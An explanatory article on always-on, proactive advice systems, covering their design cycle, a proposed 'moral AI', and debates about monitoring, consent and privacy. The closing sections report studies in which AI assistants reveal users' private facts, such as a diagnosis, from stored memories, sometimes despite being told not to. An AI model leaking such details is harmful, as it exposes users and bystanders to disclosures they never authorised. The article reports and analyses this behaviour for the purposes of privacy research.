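# Always-on advice systems and unobtrusive monitoring: privacy, consent and autonomy when help comes unasked

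## What is an always-on advice system?

An always-on advice system continuously monitors a person or their surroundings and uses what it learns to offer advice or help. A simple example is a watch that tracks its wearer's sleep and recommends an earlier night. A more capable one is a software assistant that goes through its owner's email all day and points out messages that need an answer. Both depend on passive data collection, in which sensors or software keep recording without the person having to do anything or even think about it.

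Engineers have long pursued such systems under the name "ambient intelligence", meaning surroundings that sense people and respond to their needs through computers they barely notice. The idea goes back to Mark Weiser's work on invisible computing around 1990. Philosophers later asked whether a machine that follows a person through the day, known as an artificial moral adviser, could help that person decide what is right. In 2026, Meta and OpenAI released general-purpose personal assistants that monitor a user's affairs and offer help unasked.

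The "moral AI" that Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* is a good running example of the philosophers' designs. It would monitor the physical and environmental factors affecting a person's moral decisions, make the person aware of their biases, and advise on the right course of action by that person's own values. It is only a proposal, but Savulescu and Maslen described it in enough detail to work through a decision by hand.

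### The cycle from sensing to advice

Whatever its purpose, an always-on advice system repeats a cycle in which it senses, infers the person's state or needs, decides whether to intervene, advises or acts, and learns from the response. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help on their own initiative, describes this cycle mathematically.

Sensors yield observations such as a heart rate, a location or the text on a screen, but these are rarely the information the system needs. A fast pulse, for example, may come from fear or from climbing stairs. Tang and colleagues therefore separate the observations from a hidden state with five parts: the surroundings and the progress of the current task, the person's goals and preferences, their need and its urgency, how interruptible they are, and the long-term outcome they would endorse. The system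 cannot observe this state directly, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. The new probability of a state is proportional to the probability of the latest data in that state, multiplied by the state's probability before those data, which is calculated from the earlier belief and the system's last action.

In an invented example, a phone should remind its owner of a dental appointment only if the owner has forgotten it. Out of 100 appointments, the owner forgets 10, and in 9 of those cases the phone is still at home twenty minutes beforehand. The owner remembers the other 90 but leaves late for 27 of them, so the phone is still at home then too. The phone is therefore at home in 36 cases, and the owner has forgotten the appointment in 9 of them. Knowing that the phone is at home raises the probability that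 the owner has forgotten from 10% to 25%, but the owner probably still remembers.

The system then decides whether to intervene. Tang and colleagues allow it four modes: it can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Staying silent has its own value because waiting brings in more evidence, and most moments in a continuous stream of data call for no help. If the phone gave a reminder every time it was still at home, it would produce 27 false alarms (offers made when the person did not need or want them) for 9 useful reminders. Some owners would accept that to avoid missing a dentist appointment, while others would switch the reminders off.

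If the system intervenes, it can either advise or act. Tang and colleagues call the first assisting, which means providing information, a suggestion or a draft that the person can reject. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something in the outside world. The difference is large because a person can discard a bad draft after a minute's reading but can't take back a bad email once it is sent.

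In the last step of the cycle, the system learns from the person's response. The person may accept, reject, ignore, correct or undo the help, and the system uses that response in its next estimate. Some responses are hard to interpret. An owner who ignores the dental reminder may have found it useless, or may have read it but had no time to respond.

### Reactive and proactive help

Reactive assistance is help given only in response to a request. Proactive assistance is help that the system decides to offer or carry out without a request. The two can be hard to tell apart because a device can alert someone without having decided to, as a kitchen timer does when it rings.

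Tang and colleagues judge whether an intervention is proactive by comparing what the system does with what the person has already specified in a request or a preset rule. An intervention is proactive if it meets four conditions. The system must add something that the request or rule did not contain, such as the moment of speaking, a new subgoal, or a commitment to some outside action. It must have been able to stay silent or act differently. It must choose on the basis of beliefs about the person's aims, the situation and the consequences. And its objective must include a benefit that the person endorses or that the two share in a common task. The timer is not proactive, because its owner set both the trigger and the action beforehand. Neither is an assistant that only chooses the wording or search terms for an answer the user asked for.

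An advertisement timed using the same data and the same kind of inference can meet the first three conditions. If its only objective is the seller's revenue, it fails the last one and is not proactive service under this definition. A person looking at the screen has no direct way to tell, because the screen doesn't show the system's objective.

The definition of proactive help doesn't require continuous monitoring either. An assistant with no sensors is proactive if it receives a vague instruction and asks what the user meant before going ahead. A speaker that listens all day for its name and then answers a question is always on, but its help is reactive. Most of the controversy is about systems that are both always on and proactive, which use constant data to find occasions to offer unasked help.

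Whether a system offers help unasked is also separate from whether it acts on its own. It may volunteer advice and never act on it, or it may carry out a long task by itself after an explicit order. The moral AI is an advisory system. Its advice would be reactive if a user asked which of two options was better, and proactive if it interrupted to warn a user who had asked nothing.

### How the moral AI would reach its advice

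Later writers disagree on exactly what the parts of the moral AI do. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, lists four modules: a moral environment monitor that provides morally relevant information about the user's surroundings, a moral prompter that alerts the user to morally important situations, a moral adviser that steers the user towards what they should do, and a moral observer that watches the user's behaviour.

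Klincewicz later co-wrote a rather different description of the environment monitor. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022), it tracks conditions that make the user reason better or worse, including stress, lack of sleep and hormone levels, and could then suggest postponing a decision. The paper also describes a "moral reasoning prompter", which takes the user through a series of questions, such as whether the act would cross a line they had promised not to cross, or whether they expect to feel shame afterwards. Its account of the monitor fits better with Savulescu and Maslen's own summary, which refers to factors that affect moral decision-making. A monitor of the user's surroundings might need data on where the chicken on the menu came from, while a monitor of the user's condition needs data from the user's body.

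The two descriptions of the prompter are easier to reconcile, since a system could detect a moral decision and then ask questions about it. In Savulescu and Maslen's own example, which Klincewicz quotes, the system prompts someone facing a decision about fairness to make themselves "gender-blind where possible".

Before the adviser gives any advice, the user assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list. Savulescu and Maslen's list includes the autonomy of others, benevolence, not harming others, justice, legality, environmental protection, family and other close relationships, keeping promises, and maximising overall benefit. The system then estimates how far each course of action open to the user would uphold or compromise each value, on a scale from +1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises). It adjusts these scores according to the user's weights and uses the results to suggest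 the best course.

Savulescu and Maslen describe a user who cares very strongly about not harming others (weight 1), a bit about the law (0.5) and not at all about the environment (0). In an invented example, this user has to drive a friend who has fallen ill to hospital late one evening and must decide whether to break the speed limit. The action scores for this example are also invented.

| Value | Weight | Speeding: score | Speeding: weighted | Within the limit: score | Within the limit: weighted |
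|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming others | 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Legality | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Environmental protection | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.3** | | **+0.1** |

If the system adds up the weighted scores, speeding wins by 0.3 to 0.1. A user who gave legality a weight of 1 would get the opposite advice, because speeding would then total −0.2 and driving within the limit +0.6. The advice switches once the weight on legality passes 0.6. Two people in the same situation could therefore get different recommendations. Savulescu and Maslen intended this, and they offer the design as an answer to the objection that people will never agree on a single account of right action.

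The user controls the weights, but the system supplies the action scores, which matter just as much. The +0.8 for speeding reflects the assumption that the friend's danger far outweighs the danger to other people on the road. If the system treated the danger to others as more serious and lowered the score to +0.6, the two options would tie at 0.1. Any lower score would make driving within the limit the better choice, even though the user's values had not changed.

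The scores can also be combined in different ways. Addition is the simplest reading of the proposal, but it lets a large gain on one value offset a loss on another. A more cautious rule would pick the option whose worst weighted score is least bad. Under that rule, the original user should keep to the speed limit, because the worst score is −0.5 for speeding and −0.4 for driving within the limit. A person could fill in the list of values carefully and never learn that the recommendation depended on how the scores were combined.

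The system learns through the observer. According to Klincewicz, if the user acts in ways that put legality above justice, the system adjusts its settings to match. This helps a user who guessed their weights badly at the start, because behaviour is evidence of what people value. It is less helpful to someone who acts against their own values, which O'Neill and colleagues count among the main reasons for wanting moral help. A driver who believes in speed limits but habitually ignores them out of haste or temptation would lead the system to give legality little weight, and its next recommendation would lean towards speeding.

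### Privacy, autonomy and consent

Three concepts run through the debate about these systems, and the moral AI raises all of them.

Privacy concerns what others learn about a person and how that information is shared. A record of someone's hormone levels is normal in a clinic, but the same record can violate their privacy if it is in an employer's files. The moral AI would hold such records along with a numerical profile of its user's conscience, and O'Neill and colleagues list reliance on sensitive moral data among the problems of using AI for moral self-improvement.

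Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. Savulescu and Maslen argue that their system would increase autonomy by helping people overcome psychological limitations that keep them from acting on their values. But O'Neill and colleagues worry that users will adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons.

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, knowing what it allows, and can withdraw. To build this into their model, Tang and colleagues separate the system's guesses about what the user wants from what the user has authorised. The system keeps authorisations in a ledger of permitted actions, purposes and expiry dates. It changes the ledger only after verifying that the user has consented, changed the terms or withdrawn consent. For example, a user who accepts ten suggested replies in a row has not authorised the system to send the eleventh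 without asking.

### What is on sale in late 2026

The assistants now on the market help with errands more than with ethics. According to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), OpenAI presented an early version, ChatGPT Pulse, as help for people who do not think to ask or do not know how. The products of autumn 2026 go further because they can carry out tasks as well as suggest them.

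Meta launched the AI assistant Muse in the United States in September 2026. Muse runs on a virtual computer on Meta's servers. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, reports that it can connect to and control a user's email, calendar and health information. Social Media Today adds that it draws on the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles. The user chooses which services to connect and how much access to give, for instance whether Muse may only read email or also send it.

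Albergotti describes Muse as acting on commands, but in *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta also promises "unprompted" suggestions based on details a person may have mentioned only once. Muse can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, propose a menu for a dinner party, and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. The guests are bystanders, people whose data the system captures although they don't own or use the system. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back to the user when something changes or it needs approval.

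Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Users can tell Muse to forget things, and Meta says it does not share their conversations with its advertising systems. These are Meta's claims about its own product, and the launch text shows some of their limits. Users who do not want Meta to train its models on their interactions have to opt out. Meta has also promised a later version with encryption so strong that "not even Meta" could read the data, which implies that Meta could read the data in the launch version.

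OpenAI's Dots, also launched in September, offer similar help. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of December 2, 2026, describes assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A dot can catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It can also notice, unasked, that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and check the shop's price-match policy, but it waits for the owner's approval before starting a refund request. This example illustrates the distinction between advice and action. Another of OpenAI's examples, watching for apartments that match a user's budget and preferences, may be closer to the kitchen timer, because the dot has very little left to decide if the user has set the criteria and asked for an alert.

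As a safeguard on purchases, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan (OpenAI, *Release notes*, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords.

In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger, describes his experience of testing both products. The assistants monitor his inbox, calendar and to-do list and work out what to nudge him about. Some nudges remind him of a deadline buried in a message. Others bring up old emails that answer a question in a current thread, which he says would have taken him many minutes to find. He thinks both products have struck a fair balance so far, but he expects people to switch off any assistant that interrupts too much or seems to know too much. Siegler is an enthusiast writing about his own inbox, and he says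 most people still have no idea what to do with these tools.

Muse has still drawn plenty of interest. Siegler notes that it was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. But it is free for most purposes, so it is easy to try, and its chart position doesn't show how many people use it or keep using it. Dots cost money. OpenAI first limited them to its Pro subscribers because of the computing power they need, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, as Ortiz reports. On December 2 the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Business subscribers can also use them, and OpenAI has switched them on by default for organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise.

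## Why make monitoring hard to notice?

Computing was first made unobtrusive so that it would take less of people's attention. Around 1990, a personal computer was a box on a desk that took all of its user's concentration. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's PARC laboratory in California, wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." He thought a mature technology should need almost none of its user's attention.

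Weiser's model was writing. People take in the name on a street sign without noticing that they are reading. They also stopped noticing electric motors. A factory around 1900 had a single engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys, while the manual of a typical car in 1991 listed 22 motors, and drivers had no reason to think about any of them. Weiser attributed this to human psychology. Once people have learned something well enough, they stop being aware of it, even when it is in plain sight, and can focus on other things.

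Weiser wanted hundreds of computers in every room, many of them small enough to clip on or stick to an object. Some already existed, such as the badges that identified researchers to receivers around the building, so that phone calls could be forwarded to whichever room they were in and their appointment diaries could be filled in automatically. If several people spent time in the same room, they were probably having a meeting, and it was probably about the files they had open on the room's display. Weiser also imagined proactive assistance, such as an alarm clock that senses its owner's restless rolling before she wakes and quietly asks "coffee?"

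He also saw the danger that a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room, and that bosses, officials or marketing firms could misuse the data from the badges. He proposed using encryption from the outset and adopting a rule from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world. A burglar can break through a locked door but leaves evidence, and an intruder in a computer should leave evidence too.

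### Calm technology and ambient intelligence

*The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996) later named this ideal and argued that if computers are going to be everywhere, they must stay out of the way and leave people "serene and in control". It distinguishes the centre of attention from the periphery. Drivers do not normally listen to the engine, but they notice an unusual noise at once, so they must have been keeping track of the engine all along. A calm technology stays at the periphery until it matters, moves to the centre, and then goes back. People can then keep track of more things than they could attend to directly, and can take control of any of them by turning their attention to it.

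Weiser and Brown insisted that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of what moves between the center and the periphery of attention. An assistant that may gather data quietly but decides for itself when to interrupt its owner is therefore only partly calm in their sense.

Industry and government took up the idea under the name "ambient intelligence". According to Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, Philips Research proposed it in 1999, and the European Union made it the leading theme of its information technology research for 2002 to 2006. Brey says this made 3.7 billion euros available for research in the area. Times Higher Education (2002) reports 3.6 billion for the Union's whole information society programme, so ambient intelligence itself probably received less.

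In *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), the Union's advisers wanted technology to work in a "seamless, unobtrusive and often invisible way", and the first technical requirement on their list was very unobtrusive hardware. In one scenario, a business traveller blocks all but emergency messages during a tense sales meeting. When she lifts the block afterwards, she finds a message from her heart monitor telling her to rest. The advisers also wanted an off-switch "within reach", because they feared people would come to feel controlled by the technology.

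The programme missed its target date. *AmI Innovation Narrative*, a later history, concludes that the intelligence in ambient intelligence had not matured by 2010. It quotes a review from that year that found researchers were still building systems from scratch to act out the original scenarios.

An argument that Brey attributes to David Tennenhouse, then a vice president at Intel Research, applies directly to the assistants of 2026. Someone surrounded by hundreds of networked devices can't give instructions to each of them. If every device had to wait for a command, the person would become little more than an input device, doing work the computers could do themselves. Tennenhouse concluded that computers should anticipate people's needs and act without being asked. To do that, they must also collect data without being asked.

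### The trouble with asking

An advice system can collect data quietly, or it can ask people how they are and what they want. Asking interrupts people, which is a problem when one thing the system needs to know is whether they can be interrupted. *A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress* (2026) notes that questions asked during a task are likely to disrupt it, and that people may answer carelessly or in ways that flatter them.

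People also stop answering questionnaires. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* (Zhang, Pratap and colleagues, 2023) followed 614 people in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands who had a history of depression. Participants received questionnaires on their phones, including one about their mood every two weeks. An app recorded data such as location from the phone's sensors, and a Fitbit wristband recorded sleep and activity. The table shows the share of participants still contributing each kind of data at the end of two periods. Only 313 had been in the study long enough to be included in the figures for the longer period.

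| Source of data | After 43 weeks | After 94 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 54.6% | 48.2% |
| Phone sensors | 47.7% | 39.3% |
| Fitbit | 67.6% | 54.0% |

Participants kept using the Fitbit wristband longest, as advocates of passive data collection would expect. Of the 204 people who answered the fewest questionnaires, typically only four, 91 were among the most faithful Fitbit wearers. But the phone sensors did worse than the questionnaires, even though they required nothing of participants. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the app drained batteries and used up data allowances, since it logged the phone's position every ten minutes. Low effort may also not be the only reason people kept wearing the Fitbit, since it showed them their own sleep and activity and they could keep it after the study.

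The participants who shared the least data had more severe depression at the start, with a median score of 13 on the mood questionnaire, against 9 for those who shared the most. This held for both Fitbit and questionnaire data. If the pattern is general, a mental health advice system will have the least data on the people who most need help. The pattern may not be general, because an earlier analysis of the same group, *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)* (2022), found no link between the severity of depression and the amount of data. In that analysis, only 110 of 623 people had supplied more than half of the possible data in every stream.

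Other studies had equally mixed results. In *Anything that would help is a positive development* (2024), a study of people with and without type 2 diabetes, 9.1% of the phones' motion data and 14.4% of their location data were missing, compared with a larger share of the repeated questionnaire data. But in *The Feasibility of Implementing Remote Measurement Technologies in Psychological Treatment for Depression* (2023), data from wearables declined over time in much the same way as data from questionnaires. People still have to wear, charge and synchronise a wristband, and half of the patients interviewed had chosen not to wear theirs, for reasons that included comfort and privacy.

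People don't always tire of questions, either. Participants in *Acceptability of Personal Sensing Among People With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2023) answered 79.8% of the prompts they received four times a day for three months. That rate is high, but it may not hold for an always-on advice system, which is supposed to run for years.

### Unreliable reports

Even people who answer every question may give wrong answers. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) asked 315 American adults five times a day for a week how long they had just spent sitting, standing and being active. The participants, who could earn up to $200, answered 93% of the prompts. They also wore a motion sensor on the thigh.

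People who reported on the previous two hours claimed 19 minutes of activity per hour, while the sensor recorded 6. A second group reported only on the previous five minutes and overestimated even more, claiming 25 minutes per hour against 6, which forgetting can't explain. Part of the gap probably arises because Toledo and colleagues counted only stepping as activity in the sensor data, so someone scrubbing a floor on their knees could honestly report activity that the sensor missed.

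A constant error would do little harm to a system that looks for changes in one person's habits, because the system could subtract it. But in the two-hour group, the gap between report and sensor shrank from about 15 minutes per hour on the first day to 12 on the fourth, then widened to nearly 14 by the seventh, while the activity measured by the sensor stayed fairly stable. A system that relied on those reports might have told people they were becoming less active when they were moving as much as before. Toledo and colleagues found no such drift in the five-minute group.

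Illness can also make self-reports unreliable. People with bipolar disorder can lose insight into their mood when they are unwell, and patients in the studies reviewed in *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder* (2025) felt that passive monitoring partly made up for this.

However, a system can learn some things only by asking. A motion sensor can measure how long someone sleeps but not whether the sleep was restful. A pulse or sweat sensor detects the body's reaction to stress, but *Geographic environments, daily activities and stress in Luxembourg (the FragMent study)* (2025) points out that this reaction may not match the stress the person feels.

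### Does being measured change what people do?

Another reason researchers keep measurement out of sight is that people may behave differently when they know about it. Psychologists call this measurement reactivity, or the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where experiments between 1924 and 1932 seemed to show that attention from researchers was enough to make workers produce more. Historians and economists still dispute those results.

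Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, used deception to test whether people exercise more when they know their activity is being measured. Students wore a red motion sensor for one week and a black one for another. The researchers told them that the red sensor measured physical activity and the black one measured sleep, but both sensors measured both. If people do exercise more when they know about the measurement, the students should have been more active in the red week.

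Step counts were nearly the same in both weeks. In the first experiment, 94 students wore the sensors on the wrist and took 11,255 steps a day in the red week and 11,333 in the black week. These students had known from the start what each week would supposedly measure, so some might have become more active early. In a second experiment, 75 participants wore the sensors on the hip and were therefore not told the next week's purpose in advance. The difference was again tiny, at 7,468 steps a day against 7,372. Sleep did not change either. Across all the measures, the data were between 4 and 17 times as probable if the cover story made no difference as if it did.

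The students knew in both weeks that they were wearing a monitor for a study. If wearing any monitor makes people more active, it would have done so in both weeks, and the comparison could not have detected it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that knowing *what* a device measures makes little difference, but weaker evidence about the effect of knowing that one is being measured at all. The participants were also young and already active, which left them less room to improve.

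Other studies do find an effect. Häusser and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a small average increase in activity (0.27 standard deviations), although two studies of pedometers, which count steps, account for much of it. Hammad, Alnawayseh and colleagues (2026) gave 30 men sham watches that supposedly recorded their steps and compared them with 30 men without watches, using counts from everyone's own phones (*Hawthorne Effect in Screening Ambulatory Activity Status Using Wearable Pedometers*). They report that steps rose by 56% to 82% in the watch groups. Those percentages imply more than 3,000 extra steps a day at every age, but the paper's statistical model puts the average increase at 478, so the size of the effect is unclear.

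Feedback seems to change how people behave. *Expected values for pedometer-determined physical activity in older populations* (2009) describes a study in which older adults took 400 more steps a day when they could see the count than when the researchers had sealed the display. Those extra steps are an error for a researcher measuring how far people normally walk, but they are the effect a fitness watch is sold to produce. The bipolar patients likewise said that monitoring had prompted them to exercise, protect their sleep and take their medication regularly.

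An advice system therefore has much less reason than a researcher to hide its measurements. It still has some, because a system that learns from behaviour can be misled when people act differently because they are being watched. If a driver keeps to the speed limit only because the moral AI is monitoring them, it would overestimate how much they value the law. People who know they are being observed may also censor themselves, which harms them as well as the data.

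### Effortless, unobtrusive, forgotten and covert

People often conflate four properties when they call monitoring "invisible". Monitoring is effortless if the person has to do nothing to supply the data, and unobtrusive if it does not interrupt them or draw their attention. It is forgotten if they once knew about it but no longer have it in mind, and covert if they do not know it is happening.

Weiser's self-writing diary took no effort to keep, but it wasn't secret. Its users wore the badges in plain view and could read the diary. Weiser and Brown's favourite example of unobtrusiveness without secrecy was the Dangling String, a work by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko made of eight feet of plastic cord hanging from a small motor in a corridor ceiling at PARC. Each bit of data that passed through a nearby network cable made the motor twitch, so the cord whirled noisily when the network was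 busy and hardly moved when it was quiet. It monitored a network and not people, but everyone in the nearby offices could see and hear it, and after a while it bothered no one.

People can forget about a system even if it wasn't designed to go unnoticed. In one of the European Union's scenarios, Dimitrios wears an assistant that answers calls in an imitation of his voice. He partly programmed it himself and meant to update it from time to time, but never did. He knows he has the assistant, but it deals with his wife and colleagues using instructions he no longer thinks about. This raises the question of whether his original permission still counts as consent.

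Covert monitoring can be obtrusive. Häusser's students could see and feel the black sensor all week but did not know it was recording their physical activity.

The reasons for quiet monitoring support different properties. The burden of questionnaires is a reason to make monitoring effortless, and the disruption caused by interruptions is a reason to make it unobtrusive. Of the reasons given here, only measurement reactivity favours keeping people unaware that they are being monitored. It also has the least consistent evidence and is the least relevant to a system meant to change what people do.

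### Crutzen's case for doubt

Monitoring that is entirely open can still be worrying if nobody thinks about it. Crutzen, a computer scientist at the Open University of the Netherlands, made this argument against Weiser's ideal in *Invisibility and the Meaning of Ambient Intelligence* (2006), which distinguishes three kinds of invisibility.

Mental invisibility arises when people use a tool so routinely that they no longer notice they are using it, a quality Weiser admired in written language. Methodical invisibility concerns the assumptions that designers build into a product. Users see the results but not the choices behind them, and designers may not see those choices either if they have followed standard methods without question. Physical invisibility means that devices are too small or too well hidden for people to perceive.

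The moral AI could have all three. Its sensors might be out of sight, its users might not know the rule it uses to combine scores, and they might stop checking its recommendations after a few months of sensible ones.

Crutzen objects that people don't doubt a tool they don't notice, so she thinks the danger of ambient intelligence lies more in its success than in its failures. People change how they use a tool when something makes them question it, such as when it breaks, is missing or gets in the way, examples she takes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A system that works smoothly in the background provides few such occasions, so people's habits become fixed and its designers' assumptions go unexamined.

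She concedes that daily life needs tools people do not notice, because anyone who had to decide everything consciously would be unable to act. In an emergency, a tool should require very little thought. Although habit confines people, constant doubt would paralyse them. She wants doubt to remain possible, and she considers an off-switch too crude for this. She thinks people should have many ways to adjust a system, and she cites with approval the view that they should know why it reacted as it did.

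Weiser and Brown's driver suggests a reply, since the driver ignores the engine but still notices when it sounds wrong. But this works only because a faulty engine sounds different. A phone that infers its owner has remembered a dentist appointment stays silent whether or not the inference is right, so the owner discovers a mistake only after missing the appointment. Crutzen's argument is most convincing for mistakes like this, which can't be noticed at the time, and less convincing for visible ones, such as a badly drafted email. Her argument is philosophical, and she offers no measurements of how often people stop questioning familiar tools.

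Crutzen also calls it a "stubborn misunderstanding" that people will stop thinking about a device because they can't see it. Hidden technology that does something unexpected may frighten them, since they can't control it. Brey quotes Milon Gupta, who is relieved that the things in his home are dumb because this lets him feel in control. Gupta argues that if fridges, lamps and even wall paint became smart, physically unobtrusive devices "could turn out to be psychologically obtrusive". Brey adds that people may put time and energy into working out how such objects operate in order to outsmart them.

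## What does constant monitoring do to privacy?

People are uneasy about smart objects partly because of what they record and who might learn of it. Brey thought ambient intelligence might threaten privacy more than any other information technology, because its devices work inside homes and cars, link what they record to particular people, and pass data to one another. At the extreme, they could produce a "life-log", a nearly complete and searchable record of someone's past.

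Whether such a record damages privacy depends partly on what privacy is. Philosophers have given three main answers, which Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) combine in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* to assess AI agents. Savulescu, who co-designed the moral AI, is a co-author.

### Access, control and context

On the access account, privacy is a matter of limits on what others can find out about a person. Someone who tells a secret loses some privacy, even if they tell it willingly and are glad they did. Register and colleagues distinguish two degrees of access. Access is weak when another party has only acquired the information, as when a security camera stores footage, and strong when someone has also perceived or understood it.

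On the control account, privacy depends on whether people can decide who gets information about them and how others use it. This ties privacy to autonomy. It also ties privacy to relationships, because people tell their doctor, their sister and their employer different things, and those choices help make the relationships different.

The third account is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Each norm has five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the receiver, the type of information, and the rule for passing it on. A change in any of them can turn a proper flow into a breach, as when a record of a patient's hormone levels passes from the clinic to their employer. Nissenbaum does not treat every breach as wrong. She also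 evaluates how the new flow affects the purposes of the setting, such as the patient's health, and the interests of individuals and society.

### One dinner, three accounts

In an invented example, Anna has dinner with Tom, an old friend, and tells him that she has multiple sclerosis. She has not told anyone at work. Tom's assistant has been listening through his phone, and the next morning it sends him a summary of the evening that includes her diagnosis, the name of a wine he liked, and a reminder that he promised to lend her a book.

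Anna gave Tom strong access, presumably because she thought a friend's support was worth the loss of privacy. The assistant also gives others weak access, because a copy of her diagnosis is now stored on a company's server. Nobody else gets strong access unless, for instance, an employee checks the transcript or Tom's partner opens the summary on a shared tablet.

The control account gives more grounds for objection. Anna decided to rely on Tom's discretion, and she can ask him to keep the news to himself. But she may not know that a written copy exists, and she has no user account from which to correct or delete it. Tom's control is limited too. Brey points out that people surrounded by devices like this can't approve every recording, so they have to trust settings that someone else chose.

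Contextual integrity focuses on where the information goes next. Anna spoke to Tom under the rule that friends keep confidences. The assistant is a new receiver and brings a new rule, because its summary stays searchable after Tom's memory of the conversation fades. If the assistant later reminds Tom to ask Anna how her scan went, the information goes back to Tom, whom she chose to tell, and probably helps the friendship. If it invites six people to a birthday lunch and explains that the table is near the door because of Anna's illness, it breaks her confidence, even though she may want that table. If she collapsed at Tom's house and the assistant told the ambulance crew about her condition, that would also depart from the rule between friends, but Nissenbaum's method would very likely allow it.

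Existing systems often fail in cases like the lunch, where a private detail is attached to something relevant. *PiSAs* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that serve several users, found that the systems rarely passed on personal facts unrelated to the task, with an average violation rate of 1.6%. The rate was 35.9% for unnecessary private details that accompanied relevant material, and 53.0% for details that only seemed relevant to the decision. An assistant may therefore leave Anna's salary out of the invitation but still mention her illness.

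Training a model to be more helpful can make this worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how such a model may overestimate the usefulness of what it remembers and, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Facts nobody disclosed

Anna told someone about her illness, but a long record can also reveal facts that nobody has disclosed. Someone who uses the same assistant for fifteen years leaves traces of how fast they type, how often they repeat a question, how varied their vocabulary is and how many appointments they miss. One day's data would reveal almost nothing, but changes over the years might show how quickly the person's memory is declining, perhaps before they have noticed. The estimate could also be wrong, since people miss appointments during a divorce or after a change of job, and an insurer who saw it might not look for other explanations.

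Such an inference overturns the ordinary advantage of knowing more about oneself than others do, which *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (Elliott and Soifer, 2022) calls epistemic privilege. People use that advantage to decide what to show to whom. Register and colleagues make a similar point about context by imagining a doctor who can read minds. Patients expect their doctor to learn a great deal about them, but they also expect to choose what they say.

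Short records can combine in the same way. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, mentions the booking code in another session, and later comes across a directory that explains the code. Each piece of information is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the user is attending a counselling programme at a named clinic on that day.

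Yang and colleagues wrote 288 invented histories on this pattern and fed them to six systems that store an assistant's memories. A language model then used the memories to do an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact. The model was told not to volunteer private information, and the researchers ran each task three times. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model stated the complete fact in at least two of the three runs. This rose to 22.9% when the model received the whole history instead of selected memories.

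LangMem had the lowest leak rate, which seems to be mostly because it passed on less information. It supplied the necessary details in only 60.2% of runs, and when it did, the model disclosed the fact 13.8% of the time, almost as often as with the system that had the highest rate (14.4%). These figures come from a small model that completed the task in only about a fifth of cases at best, so they are a poor guide to how often the leading assistants would disclose such facts.

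Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested stronger models and a subtler kind of leak. They gave five models invented memories of a user, including signs of one sensitive fact such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages for the user about hotels, travel and meals. None of the messages required the models to act on the sensitive fact. A separate model, playing the recipient, saw only the message and the reply and made three guesses at the user's secret. To allow for lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues subtracted how often it guessed the same secret when the replies were written without the sensitive memories.

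| Model | Named the fact | Named it despite a privacy instruction | Recipient could guess it | Recipient could guess it despite a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

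When told to protect privacy, three of the models almost never named the private fact, but they still revealed it indirectly. For example, a model booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It could instead ask only whether the room has a fridge. Protecting privacy made replies only slightly less useful, as the share that met all the user's stated requirements fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points.

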